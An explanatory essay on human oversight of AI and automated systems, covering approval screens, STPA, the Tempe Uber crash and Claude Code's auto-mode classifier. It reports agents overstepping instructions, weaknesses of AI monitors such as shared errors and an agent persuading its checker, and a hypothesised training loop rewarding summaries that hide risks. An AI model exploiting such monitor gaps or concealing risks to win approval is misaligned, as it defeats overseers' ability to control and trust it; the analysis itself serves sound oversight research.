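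Four of these changes follow principles from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026): the original request, the exact action, its combined effect and the links to evidence. The facts have to come from a record that the agent can't edit, because an agent that didn't check for open orders wouldn't report them. The screen describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the manager still has to compare the effect with the request.

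Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making clear whether an action can be reversed, and distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using colour to show whether an action is reversible, offering an option to modify the action, and pausing if nobody answers.

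The restore period makes a missed mistake less harmful, while the other changes help the manager catch it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases where they could tell whether the victim could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. Their file system holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. If undoing a mistake is easy enough, the agent may not need to ask beforehand, which leaves the operator more attention for the requests that remain.

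Hossain and colleagues tested screens like these on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with the fullest screen, so *c* rose from 45% to about 76%. Approvals of legitimate actions also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, so *f* rose from about 8% to 14%. Sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so people got better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones rather than just more suspicious of every action.

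With these rates, the formula implies that the better screen produces fewer mistakes than the conventional prompt only when more than about 16% of requests are unsafe. If approving an unsafe action does ten times the harm of rejecting a legitimate one, the better screen reduces harm whenever more than about 1.9% are unsafe. That weighting seems reasonable for permanent deletions, since a wrong rejection usually wastes only some time. These thresholds are rough because people may behave differently when unsafe requests are rare.

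Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Volunteers who saw the same facts as on the fullest screen, but in a log in time order, approved 32.5% of the unsafe actions. The adjusted estimate of the benefit from organising those facts was 7.9 percentage points, but the data were also compatible with no benefit. Decisions took a median of 33 seconds with the fullest screen and 39 with the log. The conventional prompt took 16 seconds, so an employer who replaces it with the fullest screen has to allow about twice as much time for each approval.

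### Objections to designing for attention

Users often dislike friction and may switch off the safeguards that create it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may prefer systems that let them over-rely on AI. Zhong and colleagues report that users tired of prompts often approve everything blindly, or turn on a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent run unchecked. A designer who adds friction everywhere may therefore end up with less oversight than before, which is a good reason to reserve it for a few serious decisions.

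Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance. An employer who collects review times to detect fatigue can use them to decide whom to fire. Mitchell and colleagues concede this and leave the trade-off to further work. Employers could partly address the problem by showing each reviewer their own results and showing managers only team averages, but managers would then find it harder to take a struggling reviewer off a dangerous task.

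Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for it, also applies. Reviewers who know their employer records review time can wait 30 seconds before clicking. They can also open evidence panels without reading them. Planted errors are harder to game because reviewers have to find them, but reviewers may learn what planted errors look like and miss real ones.

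A more hopeful objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. That difference is real, but their evidence that people are failing to adapt is weaker, since it includes personal blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post. Still, people don't always adapt in useful ways. The Therac-25's operators, for example, got used to its error messages and learned to press P to continue the treatment.

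*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the field for treating the variability of human performance as a liability to control. It argues that this variability is an asset, and that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. A rigid version of the approval screen, for example, would offer only "allow" and "deny", so a manager who noticed that the list had merged a father and son with the same name could act on it only by rejecting the whole job.

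### Careless approvals as a training signal

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could make future agents harder to oversee. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by what users accept. A developer who treats approvals as evidence of good work will include careless approvals in that evidence. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve quickly, which would encourage even less scrutiny.

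An invented example shows how this might happen. Suppose alert reviewers approve 90% of detailed plans and 50% of smooth summaries that leave out the risks. Tired reviewers approve 70% of the detailed plans, because they are long, and 95% of the summaries. Once tired reviewers make more than about 62% of the decisions, the summaries are approved more often than the plans, and training on approvals would reward the worse style even if nobody intended it.

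The loop remains a hypothesis. The paper calls it "potential" and doesn't show it operating in any deployed agent. Parts of it have some support. Studies cited in the paper found that people prefer and trust AI systems that flatter them, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. But the loop also requires developers to train on approvals without checking them against a better measure, such as whether the work later proved correct. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of human feedback, and see this as a further loss of human correction. The same change would weaken this loop, because a tired person's approval would have less influence on training.

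## The view that risk comes from the whole working arrangement

Even a well-designed approval screen does little to help an operator who has 400 requests to get through, or whose manager counts only how many they finish. Some safety engineers therefore study the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology and the people, procedures, incentives and organisations it works through. They expect to trace some of an accident's causes to people who never operated the machine.

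### Accidents without a broken part

Three researchers did much to shape this view. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in the 1990s that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes work towards the limits of safe operation. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, whether or not a component has broken. David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, argues that it changes their work and creates new tasks for them. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, draws on all three and expects AI to shift the risks of human fallibility elsewhere rather than remove them.

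Suppose a hospital buys a tool that warns when a patient is getting worse. The developers set the alarm threshold high because nurses had complained about false alarms. The ward manager sees that the tool is reliable and cuts the night rounds from every two hours to every four. One patient then worsens slowly, stays just below the threshold, and gets no help until the next round. An engineer who inspected each part separately would find nothing to repair, because the tool met its specification and the nurses followed their procedure. The delay happened because the developers had assumed frequent rounds while the manager had assumed a sensitive alarm.

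An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes a similar complaint about AI regulation. Each company reduces the hazards in the part it makes, but nobody checks whether these efforts add up to less harm. The essay compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although the levee's failure was only one cause of the nearly 1,400 deaths, along with weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure.

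### How working conditions change an operator's error rates

The same person can have a very different catch rate *c* and false-override rate *f* in two workplaces.

Time pressure lowers *c* because it usually takes longer to find evidence that an answer is wrong than to read the answer. It can also raise *f*. A claims reviewer with no time to open the file may reject anything that looks odd, including correct answers to unusual cases.

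Workload depends on the mix of cases as well as their number. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff then took difficult calls all day with no breaks between them, and their stress and anxiety rose. An AI that settles routine cases and passes the rest to a person could have the same effect, and a stressed reviewer may make more mistakes.

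Staffing mostly affects *c*. Suppose a test driver notices 80% of hazards in time, and a passenger who is also taking notes notices 50%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of hazards. Removing the passenger doubles this to 20%. If the driver then has to take the notes too and notices only 70% of hazards, the driver misses 30%, triple the original 10%.

A lack of authority lowers *c* even when operators notice the errors. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the workshop about people who could oversee autonomous vehicles but couldn't intervene to prevent a crash. Operators may also have formal authority but be afraid to use it. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed oppressive hierarchies and fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons people don't speak up about safety.

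Incentives can raise or lower either rate. An employer who pays reviewers for each error they report can expect *f* to rise. One who records each reviewer's mistaken overrides may lower *f*, but also *c*, because approving everything becomes safest for the reviewer. Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described surgical trainees who behaved unnaturally because they feared that an AI training system would record their mistakes. Banks pointed out that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report accidents. Neither speaker gave a measurement of *c* or *f*.

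Missing information can make a careful operator overrule a machine that is right. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened in 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps that the automatic system had correctly started, and over a third of the uranium core melted. A direct reading of the water level could have prevented this false override, even if the operators had trusted the automation no more than they did.

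### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe its four steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a wrongful refusal of benefits, and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, showing the actions each controller can take and the feedback it receives. Next, they ask how each action could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action, such as a delayed sensor reading or a manager who doesn't know how many cases the staff handle.

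The third step uses a short list of questions. For a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller, an action could be:

- Missing, if the pump fails to give a dose that the patient needs.
- Wrong, if it gives a dose to a patient whose breathing is already weak.
- Mistimed, if it gives a second dose before the first has taken effect.
- Stopped too soon or applied too long, if it cuts a dose short or keeps running after the full dose.

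An older method, failure mode and effects analysis, lists the ways each function or component can fail, then ranks them by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and detection. STPA can reveal a hazard that arises from how two parts interact even when each part works, such as the hospital's alarm threshold and its night rounds. But it doesn't score hazards, including how likely they are, so a hospital with a limited budget would still have to decide which items on a long list to deal with first.

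Rismani and colleagues introduced both methods to 30 practitioners at six companies who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews suggested that the methods could give risk assessment a structure it often lacks, but would be hard for companies to use at the industry's fast pace. The practitioners gave first impressions, so the study doesn't show whether STPA finds more hazards than other methods or prevents more harm.

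### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described it in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

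The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classed her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. At 43 mph, a car travels about 63 feet in that second. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a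 gradual slowdown.

The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

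The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the hold on braking worked as Uber intended. But the software misclassified Herzberg, and the driver broke Uber's rule against using phones, so the Tempe crash is not a pure case of an accident without a failure. The sociotechnical view is most useful for explaining why nothing made up for these two mistakes. The table applies STPA's questions to the investigators' findings.

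| Controller | Action | How it was unsafe | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake for a person crossing | Missing | It discarded earlier positions and did not expect jaywalkers |
| Driving software | Hold back hard braking | Applied too long | Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms |
| Driving software | Alert the driver | Mistimed | The alert came only after the hold ended |
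| Safety driver | Watch the road | Stopped too soon | She had a show on her phone and a monitoring task that people do badly |
| Uber | Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | Wrong | Volvo's system could conflict with Uber's |
| Uber | Check that drivers were paying attention | Missing | Supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars |
| Arizona | Review test plans in advance | Missing | The state did not require an application |

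Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber had disabled Volvo's system during self-driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

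Uber also knew about jaywalkers. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach drivers to look out for them, and drivers routinely met real ones on the road. The company's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times. But its software had no provision for jaywalkers, so Uber was relying on the driver to cover a known gap.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. A new tablet made note-taking easier, so Uber removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that GM's Cruise used two people per car. Uber's remaining driver had more to do and no colleague to notice if they used a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed some of its videos and identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. It fired nine of them and retrained the others. Yet the investigators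 found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Why Uber removed its safeguards

Macrae sorts the causes of the crash into five groups: structural (how the parts interact), organisational, technological, epistemic (gaps in what people knew) and cultural. The cultural group goes furthest beyond the NTSB's findings, because it concerns the pressures behind Uber's decisions. Companies in the industry competed on how many miles their cars had driven themselves, and this reportedly influenced Uber's move to a single driver. In November 2017 Uber reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed the software's emergency braking a few days later. Staff had no authority to ground cars they thought unsafe, and serious incidents could take days to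 review.

This resembles the gradual movement towards danger that Rasmussen described. Removing the second person saved labour, and holding back the brakes made the ride smoother. Each change might have been tolerable with the other safeguards still in place, but each made the car depend more on one person's attention.

Macrae's evidence is weaker for motives than for events. Of the 48 documents in the analysis, 23 are press reports, and much of the material on Uber's culture comes from them. Macrae also finds 24 patterns of risk in this one crash but does not compare Uber with a company that had the same habits and no fatal accident. It is therefore hard to tell which patterns made a death more likely and which are simply common in technology companies. Macrae calls the framework provisional.

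### Why blame falls on the nearest operator

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the organisation's role, calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal (2019). A commentary on Visual Expert, a human factors website, describes the official conclusion as surprising because the investigators accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation.

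Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who had only limited control over what an automated system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it.

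Operators get blamed partly because their mistake usually comes last and is easy to describe, while the design decisions behind it may involve dozens of people over several years. Early news coverage can then shape how the public explains the accident long afterward. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Later inquiries drew attention to the misleading control room, and it emerged that managers had cut corners on testing valves. But according to Elish, popular accounts continued to blame the operators.

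The idea fits Three Mile Island better than Tempe. The plant's operators acted on wrong information, while Uber's driver could have put her phone away and would then probably have seen Herzberg. She deserves some of the blame, but it would be a mistake to blame only her, because a replacement driver would have had the same dull task, the same lack of supervision and the same disabled automatic braking. Uber later addressed these conditions. It put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second hold and let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

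### The Minab school strike

The role of AI in a more recent disaster, at a school in Minab, Iran, remains in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) covers the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November.

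Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

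These statements are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that an old record listed a school as a military building. Software could process the record correctly, and an officer could check the result against the same record and approve it. The officer would be a human in the loop but would catch almost none of the errors of this kind. The pace of the strikes, 1,000 targets in a day or one every 86 seconds, also suggests hurried review. It doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, though, because many teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared targets before the war.

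To judge how much AI contributed, an outside analyst would need to know what the software recommended, how old its data was, who received the warnings and what they could do about them. Nobody outside the investigation can make that judgment without the Pentagon's findings.

### Adding the organisation to the risk formula

Some engineers want to include working conditions in the calculation of risk itself. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, a paper from December of that year, start from a standard definition of risk as a list of accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and a set of possible consequences. They then multiply it by a factor for "socio-technical alignment", or STA:

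risk = STA × {(scenario, likelihood, consequences), for every scenario}

The STA factor is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, a value above 1 increases it, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged. STA depends on a technical score, a human score and an organisational score. The technical score covers things such as how clearly the AI's developers explain its limits. The human score covers operators' competence and trust, and the organisational score covers safety culture and training. All three scores have to be good for STA to fall below 1.

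The paper's example is a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Operators who are warned can act before the station shuts down automatically. The paper compares a basic design with one that adds two safeguards, a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. Flehmig and colleagues point out that these safeguards could reduce risk but could also increase it if operators don't understand the monitor or don't know what to do when it disagrees with the AI. A conventional assessment would tend to count them as reducing risk.

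That warning is sensible, but an assessor can't yet use the formula to tell whether it applies. The paper gives no rule for combining the sub-scores and never calculates STA for either design. It acknowledges that how to measure and weight the sub-scores is unsettled, and that the example does not validate the method. Suppose a conventional assessment puts the basic design's risk at 10 units and the safeguarded design's at 6, and that the basic design has an STA of 1. The safeguarded design is safer if its STA is 1.5, which gives 9 units, and more dangerous if it is 1.8, which gives 10.8. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about the STA, and the choice of design depends on it.

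A single multiplier also treats every scenario alike. Better training might help operators respond to a slow leak that the AI has predicted, but it would do nothing about a hose that bursts too quickly for anyone to react. Yet lowering STA reduces both risks by the same proportion. STA therefore cannot change which scenario ranks as the most serious, so it does not help in deciding what to fix first.

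The upper limit of 2 also looks arbitrary. For the reviewer with 72 seconds per case, the workload alone made the team's error rate about 2.4 times as high. An assessor who had assumed proper checking could not correct the estimate even by using the worst possible STA.

Assessors would do better to adjust each scenario separately, by asking how staffing, training or missing information changes *c* and *f* in that case. Flehmig and colleagues partly do this when they discuss how the safeguards might affect particular events at the fuelling station. They also concede that the conventional equation can already include such influences, though assessors may overlook them. For now, STA is more useful as a reminder to consider the organisation than as a multiplier.

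### Whether anyone remains responsible

Critics can object that attributing an accident to the whole working arrangement gives nobody in particular a reason to act. If the programmers, the managers, the driver and the state all contributed to Herzberg's death, each can blame the others. A company might also prefer announcing a "safety culture" programme to paying for a second person in every car.

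An STPA diagram is a partial answer because it attaches each action to a controller. Every row of the Tempe table lists either a person who could have acted differently or a machine whose designers could have. The NTSB's recommendations were equally specific. It told Uber to finish setting up a safety management system and Arizona to require that testing applications include a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety assessments from companies and to evaluate them.

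The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay suggests another way to keep duties manageable, which is for organisations that deploy an AI to assess the risks of their own uses of it but not "systemic" risks. A hospital, for example, would have to consider its alarm threshold and its night rounds together, but not the effect of AI on medicine as a whole.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the gaps between the parts, and that person needs enough independence to slow the work down. At Uber, the head of operations had also acted as safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the test cars and judging whether they were safe. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department.

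The objection is stronger about priorities. A long list of contributing causes doesn't show which one to tackle first, and the most fundamental cause may take the longest to change. Uber expected its safety management system to take four to five years to implement in full, but it had Volvo's emergency braking working alongside its own software about nine months after the crash.

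## The view that people should make fewer of the decisions

Some people would let machines make every kind of decision that machines make better than people do, and save people's attention for setting goals and limits and for dealing with unusual cases. Volvo's emergency braking, for example, can stop a car whether or not anyone is watching the road.

### From Fitts's list to Meehl's comparison

The idea of dividing work by relative ability goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In its 11 statements comparing people and machines, machines were better at strength, speed and routine work, and people were better at improvising, judgement and inductive reasoning (drawing general conclusions from particular cases). Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious than a designer who took the list literally and automated everything machines did better.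 They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and they doubted that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it failed.

Any such list goes out of date as AI improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that on well-defined tasks where AI has overtaken human experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or beating them in one to two years.

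In 1954 another psychologist, Paul Meehl, compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the evidence in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did at least as well in all of the roughly 20 studies Meehl had. Their later count covered 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the expert.

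In most of these studies, the experts had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted college freshmen's grades from test scores, a personality inventory, a long personal record and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

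*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains why this happens. Suppose 100 applicants to a course have identical records, and 70 of them will pass. A formula that predicts a pass for everyone is right 70 times. A tutor who predicts 70 passes and 30 failures, but can't tell which applicants will pass, is right about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). More generally, if people judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction for any set of recorded facts depends only on how often the outcome follows those facts. The tutor can beat the formula only by knowing something that isn't in the record.

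Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know such things. A table might show that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays at home. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they depart from the formula, and ignoring them if the formula has the better record. The caseworker who remembers a claimant's phone call from the hospital would probably pass this test, but one acting on a hunch might not.

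Recht stresses that Meehl's result applies only to questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. Meehl thought open-ended questions required human expertise, and most of what an AI agent does is open-ended. But whether to allow a particular command is a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, which is much closer to the problems Meehl studied. Still, the answer often depends on what the user wanted, which the user may never have written down.

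### Why review can do harm

The case for fewer human decisions is strongest where the machine is clearly more accurate than people. A reviewer then has to be very selective about overriding it to avoid adding errors, as the break-even condition shows. Pooled experiments also suggest that people who work with a stronger AI often do worse than the AI alone.

Human review causes delay even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. If a bank holds 1,000 payments for a person to check and ten are fraudulent, the check delays 990 legitimate payments.

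Human oversight can also give false reassurance. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency that expects its reviewers to catch mistakes may test a tool less thoroughly before buying it.

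Margondai and colleagues would have people specify the task, handle exceptions, check results with expertise they keep up, and be accountable. They would automate the rest "explicitly rather than implicitly". Automation is implicit when, for example, a reviewer approves cases without reading them.

### Three ways to divide the decisions

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day that might need checking, and its operator has an hour to spend on them. If the operator has to approve every action, each one gets nine seconds.

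Limits set in advance don't take up the operator's time. A company can give the agent a copy of the database instead of the live one, or cut off its access to the internet. These limits hold however tired the operator is, but they are crude. For example, a rule against deleting anything also stops the agent from clearing temporary files. People tend to loosen rules that get in their way. In June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had created standing permissions for commands, many of them broad enough to let almost anything run.

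The third arrangement is an automatic check that refers only some actions to a person. If it refers 12 of the 400, the operator has five minutes for each. Suppose the operator catches 20% of dangerous actions with nine seconds for each and 80% with five minutes. If the check refers 90% of the dangerous actions, the overall catch rate rises from 20% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). If it refers only a quarter of them, the rate stays at 20% (0.25 × 0.8) because the operator never sees the rest.

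Developers often combine these arrangements. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did so in Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a system in which a second AI model handles most approvals. Anthropic's main reason was approval fatigue. Users were accepting 93% of permission requests, and some avoided the requests by switching off every check.

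Auto mode sorts actions into three groups. Actions that only read information or that the user has specifically allowed go ahead. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them. Everything else goes to the second model, the classifier, which makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. When it blocks an action, the system tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user what to do.

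In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had really overstepped its instructions. If both rates held in normal use, the classifier would prevent more mistakes than it caused whenever more than about one action in 200 was dangerous. A wrong block also usually requires only a retry. But the 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

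In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

By August Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also found that users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the agent's proposed plans. This fits the idea that people's attention is better directed at goals than at single steps, although users may reject a sound plan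 simply because they want something else.

Anthropic is describing its own product and benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a developer protecting a live database might well do better. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which the testers rejected harmless commands. Even so, the testers' carelessness would have to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

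### Four tasks

The person's role should depend on whether the person or the machine is better at the task, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can undo it. The table applies these criteria to four invented tasks.

| Task | Stakes | Can someone undo it? | What the machine decides | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a program's source files | Low | Yes, from saved versions | Each edit | Sets the goal and reviews the finished change |
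| Sending a clinic's appointment reminders | Low | No | Whom to remind and when | Approves the wording and limits, then reads a sample |
| Freezing a bank card that a thief may be using | High | Mostly, within minutes | The freeze | Sets the threshold and helps customers who object |
| Operating on a slow-growing tumour | High | No | An estimate of the chance that it will spread | Surgeon and patient make the decision |

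One reminder sent to the wrong patient is a nuisance, but the agent would seriously breach privacy if it sent 10,000 messages that mention a diagnosis. The clinic should therefore limit how many messages the agent can send and give it no access to medical details.

The bank card is the most contentious case. Bengio and colleagues describe a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of significant actions by agents, including high-stakes decisions. A bank that followed this rule literally would have someone approve each freeze while the thief kept spending. Supporters of fewer human decisions would freeze the card at once and have staff answer the phones, so they can quickly help a traveller whose card has stopped working.

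Deciding whether to operate combines a prediction with a choice. A model may well be better than the surgeon at estimating whether the tumour will spread, and a strict follower of Meehl would let the surgeon adjust that estimate only if the surgeon's past adjustments had proved right. But the choice also depends on how much risk the patient will accept to avoid an operation, which should not be predicted from other patients' records.

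### Objections and replies

As Bainbridge warned, automation leaves people with the hardest work, so a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in an ordinary mix of cases may catch far fewer in the cases that remain. Anthropic's figures hint at this. The testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

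Supporters reply that the hard cases were always there, and that an operator with 12 cases can study each one properly. That helps if the answer is in the file and the operator only needed time to find it. The 136 studies provide little evidence about how people perform when they handle only selected cases, because Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which only the experts could decline to make a prediction.

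Operators who make fewer decisions also get less practice. The 1951 report predicted this for pilots who relied on autopilots. The usual remedies are to have operators regularly work without AI and to plant errors for them to catch, but both take up some of the time that automation saves.

An automatic check may also share the machine's errors. When Anthropic published its March account, the classifier was a Claude model too. If training has led both models to misinterpret a vague request in the same way, the second adds little protection. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also withholds the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Neither measure helps when both models share a misunderstanding. Fixed rules help more, and auto mode now has some. It is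 designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, whatever permission the user seems to have given. A company could also use a checker from a different developer. Bengio and colleagues warn that as developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody saw the action. If the classifier lets an agent delete a customer's data, the blame could fall on the user who left auto mode on, the employer who allowed it or Anthropic. Supporters of automation answer that signing an unread approval only makes responsibility look clear, and that explicit automation at least makes it clear who chose the limits. That answer is reasonable for a software company but poor for a claimant who wants to know why they lost a benefit. Recht makes the related point that a rule judged by its average results can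 ignore benefits to an individual that a doctor or judge would consider.

However, the arrangement can vary by decision and over time. An agency can let software approve straightforward claims but require a caseworker to decide every refusal. It can also require human approval for more decisions at first, then for fewer as the system proves reliable, and for more again if the system becomes outdated. Recht notes that medical risk scores become ineffective within a few years but may stay unchanged for decades.

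Choosing task by task does require someone to sort the tasks correctly, and agents can misjudge which kind of task they have. Anthropic designed auto mode to catch, among other dangers, an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. If the operator has exempted test copies from approval, that agent could delete the shared resource without asking.

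## Does adding a person to an AI reduce errors?

The case for giving people fewer decisions depends on whether they add more errors than they remove. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes, or measured differences in performance, from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the teams did better than people working alone, which researchers call augmentation. They did not achieve synergy, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the average team did worse than the better of the two partners.

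The analysis reports both results as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 70 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. The augmentation result, *g* = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), would put the average team at about 75. If the better partner averaged 80, the synergy result, *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), would put the team at 76.5. Neither interval includes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either result.

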